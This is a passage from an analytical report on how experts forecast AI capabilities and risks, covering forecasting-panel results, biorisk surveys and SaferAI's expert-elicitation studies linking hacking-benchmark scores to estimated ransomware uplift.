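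The panelists' forecasts were more clearly wrong in the fourth wave, in November and December 2025. They forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

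The test was tiny, though. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems and each of the four leading models had solved one. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the error was real but amounted to about three problems. The four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so a forecaster who counted every problem that at least one of them had solved would have started from 20% instead of 7%.

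Some of the panel's forecasts remain open. In the fifth wave, superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to calling this "bullish". By July 2026 the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on the test, but the panel had forecast when AI would beat them.

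de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that announcement along with a personal change of mind. In 2025 de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and had doubted that they were the right tool for the job. A year later de Neufville thought they were close, and still considered the first verdict probably true when written. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and so has an interest in the matter, but this is roughly how someone who isn't anchored should behave: the old judgment stays attached to the old models.

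### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In the second wave of the survey, in August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 50% or more and another quarter giving 10% or less.

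Many of those who gave low figures cited the record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions kept arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years would be

1 − e^(−t/25)

which comes to 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. These are the chances that anybody would solve a problem, with or without AI. The median expert's first two figures are almost identical to them. That may be a coincidence, but it means that a person could have arrived at the panel's forecast for 2030 by assuming that AI would make no difference to the pace of discovery and would merely share the credit.

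Other sceptics reasoned from what models could not yet do. They noted that models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, and that olympiad questions can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One specialist wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but did not seem capable of any creative mathematics. Several thought that language models would never be enough and the field needed entirely new architectures.

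On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Anthropic's Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

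The specialist who saw no creativity in the models of 2025 may have described them correctly, but was mistaken to treat that description as a forecast for 2030. Of all the reasons the panel gave, this one comes closest to anchoring on a current model's flaws. The argument about architecture was no more accurate. The respondents who made it had ruled out large language models, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes Claude as one.

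The base-rate argument failed for a different reason. A record of one solution in 25 years is good evidence only while the people and tools working on the problems stay much the same. Forecasters who relied on that record had not adjusted for AI, but they may have had no opinion about how often chatbots make mistakes.

The optimists weren't entirely right either. Many relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The proof in November 2026 came from another company and settled a different problem. The optimists' more general arguments held up better, particularly that computers can verify mathematics and that models would work alongside people and tools such as Lean.

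A third group of sceptics may still be right on a technicality. They pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, and that it took more than seven years in the only case so far. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute has said that a computer check alone does not satisfy its rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. If the panel's question required an award, the answer for 2027 would be no, and a delay of seven years would make the answer for 2030 no as well. These forecasters would then score well on a question about AI's ability because of how long the institute takes to award the prize.

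If the proof itself is enough, the result favours the more optimistic experts. An expert at the upper quartile gave 20% for 2027 and one at the lower quartile gave 3%, so the first expert considered the outcome nearly seven times as likely as the second did. A single result doesn't refute the median forecast of 10%.

### Which limitations experts expected to last

In the second wave, panelists also forecast what share of the panel's experts would call each of seven model limitations serious at the end of 2030.

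| Limitation | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what it doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalising to unfamiliar problems | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

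The median expert expected only about a third of colleagues to worry by 2030 about invented facts and shallow answers, the flaws people most often remember. This is some evidence that experts don't simply project a chatbot's familiar failings into the future. They were more concerned about physical work and unfamiliar problems, which are closer to what limited the beginners in Active Site's laboratory.

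The forecasts for hallucination and metacognition are hard to reconcile, because a model that could tell when it didn't know something should be much less likely to invent an answer. Google's models gave fewer false answers in 2026 largely because they declined to answer when they didn't know. Perhaps respondents expected search tools to hide the problem without fixing it, or were thinking mainly of continual learning, which the question grouped with metacognition.

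It is easy to misread these percentages as probabilities that a flaw will persist. Suppose that an expert sees a 30% chance that hallucinations will still be common in 2030, in which case 80% of the panel would call them serious, and thinks that otherwise only 15% would. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 15% ≈ 35%

Another expert might give the same answer while being sure that hallucinations will be rare and that 35% of the panel will complain anyway.

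Some respondents may themselves have confused the two quantities. Another of the panel's questions asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The pseudonymous writer titotal found that the institute's report presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its text. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question the same way, and the question about limitations uses similar wording.

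### Two biorisk surveys with the same answer

The median expert in the institute's first biorisk survey put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the VCT, as o3 did in April 2025. Parry and colleagues began their survey later that year, and the median was again 0.3%. It looks as though experts did not raise their estimates even after seeing AI reach the level they had said would increase the risk.

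But the two surveys questioned different groups, and nobody has shown that any individual forecaster failed to change their estimate. The middle half of the later forecasters' estimates also ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so an exact match between the two medians means very little. Still, at least three-quarters of the later forecasters gave 1% or less, and a slightly different mix of people would not have raised the median to 1.5%.

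The wording also differed. Only the second survey counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage as well, which should make the event a little more likely, so the change wouldn't explain that survey's low figure.

A better explanation is that the later group would never have given an estimate of 1.5% on the basis of a test score. Its median reached only 1.3% even assuming that half of all beginners with AI could complete the core laboratory tasks, which would be much stronger evidence of danger than a written test. Either its members gave lower estimates in general, or they had seen what o3 was like and concluded that the test mattered less than the first group had supposed. The second would be a sensible revision, although it can look just like raising the standard after a model has met it.

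Safeguards could also have kept the estimate down. By the time of the second survey, Anthropic and OpenAI had added protections against biological misuse, and a forecaster who trusted those protections could accept that o3 had made the world more dangerous and still answer 0.3%. Or the later group may have anchored on the earlier survey's 0.3%, which had appeared in the press that July, rather than on the flaws of current models.

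The institute could settle much of this by telling the original 68 respondents about o3's result and asking both questions again. Respondents who accepted that o3 had met the condition, but still gave 1.5% for the conditional question and 0.3% for the unconditional one, would have to point to safeguards or admit to an inconsistency. Those who had lowered their 1.5% estimate could explain what o3 lacked.

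The forecasters' accuracy on other questions is little help in choosing between the estimates. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions held no consistent view about long-term risks. In Parry and colleagues' survey, those who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results gave a somewhat lower median estimate than the whole group, but the difference is small compared with the range of estimates.

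A third 0.3% figure, for a different risk, has since appeared. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites it from the panel's ninth wave as the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, which the panel defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's conditional forecasts as 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Leaving aside the moderate scenario, a person who held all three views would put the chance of rapid progress at about 24%. If that person became convinced that progress was rapid, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise from 0.3% to 1%, even if they had learned nothing new about how AI could cause one.

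## Cyber risk studies that ask about a stated capability, not a date

The panel's conditional forecasts assumed "slow" or "rapid" progress, and two experts could easily interpret either word differently. The research organisation SaferAI uses a more specific condition in its studies of cyberattacks. It shows security specialists a hacking puzzle, tells them to assume an AI model can solve it, and asks how well a criminal group would do with that model. The specialists don't have to guess when such a model will arrive, so a low opinion of today's models should affect their answers less, though it can still influence the details they have to imagine.

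### From a puzzle to an estimate

In SaferAI's first study, the puzzles came from Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks that AI Digest's respondents also made forecasts about. Its creators list how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick one factor in an attack scenario, such as the chance that the group creates working malware, and tell the experts its value without AI.
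2. They describe a puzzle and ask the experts to assume that it is the hardest one the model can solve.
3. Each expert estimates the factor for a group that has the model.
4. The researchers repeat this with harder puzzles and draw a curve through the answers.
5. When a real model appears, they look up its test results and read the estimate off the curve.

A forecast for a particular date needs one more ingredient:

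expected value at date t = Σ (chance that the best model is at level i at date t) × (experts' estimate for level i)

Security specialists can estimate the risk from a stated capability, while people who follow test scores estimate the chance that models reach it. Forecasters who misjudge the pace of progress, as those who put the virology milestone after 2030 did, would get that chance wrong without affecting the risk estimates. The experts also assume that the attacking group has full access to the model, so refusals should not lower their estimates.

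The condition specifies only one ability, so experts have to infer the others. Murray and colleagues encourage them to consider what else a model that solves the puzzle could probably do, but experts can judge this only from models they know. In a later SaferAI study, experts disagreed about whether a model that was excellent at hacking would also be better at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that abilities had tended to improve together in earlier models, but that newer training methods had weakened the link. That may be right, but it is also a generalisation from existing models.

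Experts may also make different assumptions about how reliable the model is. The first study didn't define "can solve", and some experts wanted to know whether the model solved the puzzle once or consistently. SaferAI's methodology now defines it as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Without that definition, someone used to erratic chatbots might picture a model that succeeds half the time, and the difference would compound over several steps, as in the clock example.

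### Five experts and a curve

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published the first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, in March 2025. They invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The published answers to the three hardest puzzles come from only five people, because the researchers excluded two who had misread the question.

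The two-hour workshop took place online. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a summary and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. They started from a 25% chance that the criminals would succeed without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another project. The table gives the average of the revised estimates.

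| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They got the 30% to 35% range by reading the curve at the level that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had reached in tests. They did not ask the experts about any particular model.

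The published chart shows those three models as reference points, but the experts probably did not see them before answering. The researchers say they gave the experts the baseline and the puzzle summaries, and mention no model scores. One expert nevertheless wrote that they believed models could already solve the easiest puzzle, and that any substantial uplift from such a model might already be visible in the real world. This is a sensible use of current experience, but it assumes that criminals were using the models well and that someone would have noticed the uplift.

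The estimate for current models also depended on who had tested them. Cybench's creators found that models working without guidance solved nothing that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Government testers ran some of the same models with their own software, and the models reliably solved most puzzles of up to 32 minutes. Interpolating linearly between the first two averages in the table gives an uplift of about 4 points for 11 minutes and about 8 for 32 minutes. Shallow answers are now a problem for testers rather than experts, and Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, every estimate that relies on their results will be too low.

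The design's main advantage, which became clear within the year, is that the experts' estimates can be applied to later models without asking the experts again. By the end of 2025, the best score on Cybench was 82%. If the model with that score had solved the puzzles in order of difficulty, it would fall between the third and fourth rows of the table, where the experts' averages were 35% and 48%. But few harder puzzles remained, so the curve would soon be of little use for distinguishing between better models.

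### Why the two groups disagreed

For the hardest puzzle, group A expected 47 points of uplift and group B expected 13. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve this puzzle would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks involve many connected problems rather than one self-contained puzzle, and that few people know how to use a model effectively.

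Only the point about using models well depends much on today's AI. One member of group B wrote that "building LLM tools is still hard", which was true in early 2025 but might not hold for a model able to solve the hardest puzzle. The argument about connected problems would apply to any model that was good only at puzzles, so someone could accept it without having a low opinion of current models. Group B's low estimates are therefore weak evidence of anchoring on current models' flaws.

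The discussions may have widened the gap. Before the first one, every answer was between 25% and 35%, except for one expert's, which began at 75% and came down to 30%. After one discussion, group A's answers to the next puzzle ranged from 35% to 55% and group B's from 25% to 30%. The harder puzzle could have exposed an existing disagreement, but by the end both remaining members of group B answered 38%. The overall average of 58% was at least 12 points away from every individual answer.

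The workshop also introduced anchors. Some first answers were 25.1% or 25.5%, which look like small additions to the forecasters' baseline of 25%. The researchers partly wanted this, since uplift is a change from the baseline, but any error in the baseline would carry over into the experts' answers. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. But the average estimate hardly changed between the 42-minute puzzle and the two-hour one, which one expert considered more tedious than creative.

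### A longer study with the IDEA protocol

The experts' short deliberation time was an obvious weakness. Murray, Quarks and colleagues gave their experts much more time in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered a gang of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, lock their data and demand a ransom. The study covered ten factors to estimate, from the number of such gangs to the cost of recovery, with five test tasks for each.

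Both studies followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the December version, the steps worked like this:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studied the material alone and gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them.
- **Discuss.** The experts met online to compare reasons, with superforecasters running the discussion. The aim was to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the experts did not have to agree.
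- **Estimate.** Each expert privately revised their figures.
- **Aggregate.** The researchers combined the answers mathematically. Their simulation repeatedly picked one expert at random and used that person's figures for the whole attack, which kept disagreements visible instead of averaging them away.

Murray and colleagues' methodology also includes simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting, because security specialists may have little practice with probabilities. The superforecasters probe the experts' reasons.

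The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attacks a year, than about the chance that a step succeeds. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 70% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.43 at most, while the number of attacks has no such ceiling. But experts also had less to go on when they imagined a model far beyond any they had used, and nothing kept their guesses about quantities close together.

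Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The low values suggest that some experts did not adjust their ranges for how unusual their answers were. The correlation does not measure accuracy, because an expert who is confident and far from the average may still be right.

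### Two odd answers

One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. Criminals can decline to use a model, so having one should hardly ever make them three times less effective, although a model that misled them could set them back somewhat. The expert more likely had a different baseline in mind. Suppose the researchers say that a gang makes 30 attacks a year, but the expert believes it makes five and thinks the model would double that. The expert would answer ten, a third of the stated baseline, despite believing in a large uplift. Asking for the expert's own baseline first would reveal the difference.

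Another expert gave the same estimate for a factor whichever task the model could solve. In the anchoring formula, k would be zero if the expert had pictured the same familiar model every time. But an unchanging estimate can also be correct. Several experts argued that a ransom depends largely on what the company can afford and on its policy about paying, and on that view a more capable model changes little. Both explanations produce the same figures, so researchers need the written reasons to tell whether an expert failed to imagine a better model or believed that other factors limit the outcome.

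### Out-of-date test results

Even if experts imagine the stated model perfectly, researchers can still make a mistake in the final step, when they decide which point on the curve matches a real model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench was equivalent to solving about the 20 easiest of 42 puzzles, up to one that took the fastest human team 45 minutes. The experts had not given estimates for that level, so Murray and colleagues used the experts' estimates for an 11-minute puzzle, the next easier one for which they had them. One reason to round down is that the model solved nearly every puzzle under 21 minutes but only half of those between 21 and 90. Still, rounding down tends to make the estimate for current models too low.

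The study's other test, BountyBench, uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The best available result was for o3, which had come out in April, and Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of newer results probably led them to underestimate current uplift. This version lag came from the available test results, not from any expert's memory.

The o3 result also shows how artificial the condition is. Experts who pictured a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty were picturing one that did not exist. o3 solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47 and failed the rest, which the researchers treated as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest. This uneven pattern may be partly due to the ranking, which the researchers produced with the help of AI.

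### Simulated experts

Only the ransomware scenario had human estimates. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which should not happen if an AI that can solve the harder task can also solve all the easier ones. The human experts were more consistent, but possibly only because they saw all the tasks at once.

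The simulated experts also argued that current AI tools could mislead highly skilled spies and slow them down. The modelled risk of espionage was lower with current AI than with no AI, partly for that reason and partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which reduced the average. A language model's training data mostly describe older models, so a simulated expert may also have a version lag. Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to judge AI risk with the kind of system under assessment. Simulated experts cost little and are useful for finding badly worded questions, but they are a poor check on whether human experts underrate AI.

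### Comparing the remedies

Researchers could change what experts see before they answer, who answers, or how often. Each change addresses a different error and can introduce another.

| Remedy | Error it could reduce | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from recent models | Judging by an older model | Organisers may choose untypical examples |
| Supervised use of a model without refusals | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability | An impressive session may become the new anchor |
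| Charts of past progress | Assuming progress is slow | Experts may extend the line without thinking about limits |
| A record of the models each expert has used | None directly, but it makes anchoring testable | One panel has too few people for a comparison |
| Forecasters on the panel | Poor use of probabilities and baselines | They may know little about the technical steps |
| New estimates after each model generation | Outdated views of AI | High cost, and reluctance to change an earlier answer |

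The evidence for showing experts transcripts is indirect. Transcripts are cheaper than a session with a model, and every expert can read the same ones. Organisers should draw them at random from a test and state the model's overall score, since a hand-picked success could mislead experts as badly as a remembered failure. People in the experiment kept trusting an adviser that visibly learned, which is a reason to include an older model's answers to the same questions.

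OpenAI and Active Site both arranged access to models without the usual safeguards for their trials, but neither tested whether this improves anyone's forecasts. Estimating access separately from ability would be simpler. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common safety limits across AI companies. They multiply the harm expected from a model by a factor for how the company releases it. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for freely downloadable models. A security specialist can then ignore refusals when judging a model's ability. Supervised sessions are probably worth the trouble mainly in biology, where experts may have seen little except refusals.

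Trend charts are relevant only to questions about dates. A chart might have helped the panel that forecast task lengths in spring 2026, which had a current figure but seems to have assumed slow growth. SaferAI's experts didn't need one because they already knew from the question what the model could do, and a steep line could only have given them another anchor.

Researchers can test for some anchors with almost no extra effort. They could show half of the experts the puzzles from easiest to hardest and the other half the reverse order, then compare the answers. They could also compare the answers of experts who see a strong transcript or demonstration with those of experts who see a typical one.

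Asking each expert which models they have used, and when, would take a minute. The named participants in the March study included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of security companies, who probably knew the latest models well, so version lag is an unlikely reason for group B's low estimates. Experts' answers to the question would replace that guess with data. Nine people are too few for a comparison, but researchers could pool the answers if every study asked the same question. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured logging the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, with the evidence for them. The same log could include the experts' experience of AI.

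Forecasters may be most useful for estimating how people perform without AI. In Active Site's trial, superforecasters made the most accurate predictions about unaided beginners, while virologists may have been closest on the effect of AI. A mixed panel could likewise rely on forecasters for unaided performance and subject experts for AI's effect, although one trial is weak evidence for this. Researchers should collect every first estimate before any discussion, as SaferAI did in December but not in March.

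### What re-asking would cost

An expert who gives four numbers for each of fifty estimates, in two rounds, provides up to 400 numbers. According to Murray and colleagues, one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. Nine experts working on nine scenarios each would therefore need up to 81 such months, and several leading models might come out before they finished.

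The workshop participants generally preferred to update estimates after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable model or the failure of a core assumption, rather than only on fixed dates. Estimates tied to a capability need less updating than estimates tied to a year, because they already cover a new model that simply solves harder problems. New answers are worth collecting when models can solve nearly everything on the test, or when a real model has the stated ability but proves much more or less useful than experts had imagined. Even then, researchers could limit the questions to the few factors that affect the result most.

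A different test might help more than any of these changes to the elicitation. Experts in the March study disagreed most about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, and Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles won't resolve this. Anterola and colleagues instead use an exercise where AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Experts told that a model could finish that exercise would have less to imagine. Group B's objection about connected problems would be weaker, though real companies also have defenders who respond.

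Better judgments about AI would still leave large uncertainties elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI would add 40% to that harm and an anchored expert says 20%, the estimated addition falls from $200 billion to $100 billion. But even with the correct 40%, the interval for current losses gives an addition of anywhere from $40 billion to $400 billion. Anterola and colleagues also use their own illustrative assumptions for attack volumes and success rates, which they would like to replace with IDEA estimates and other data. For biology, they found the evidence too weak to propose a numerical limit.

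Nobody can yet say whether SaferAI's experts were right. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. They also predict that ransomware gangs will each carry out substantially more attacks once models can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies could check this against their own records. But models will keep improving while the gangs learn to use them, so it will be hard to tell which level of capability caused any increase.
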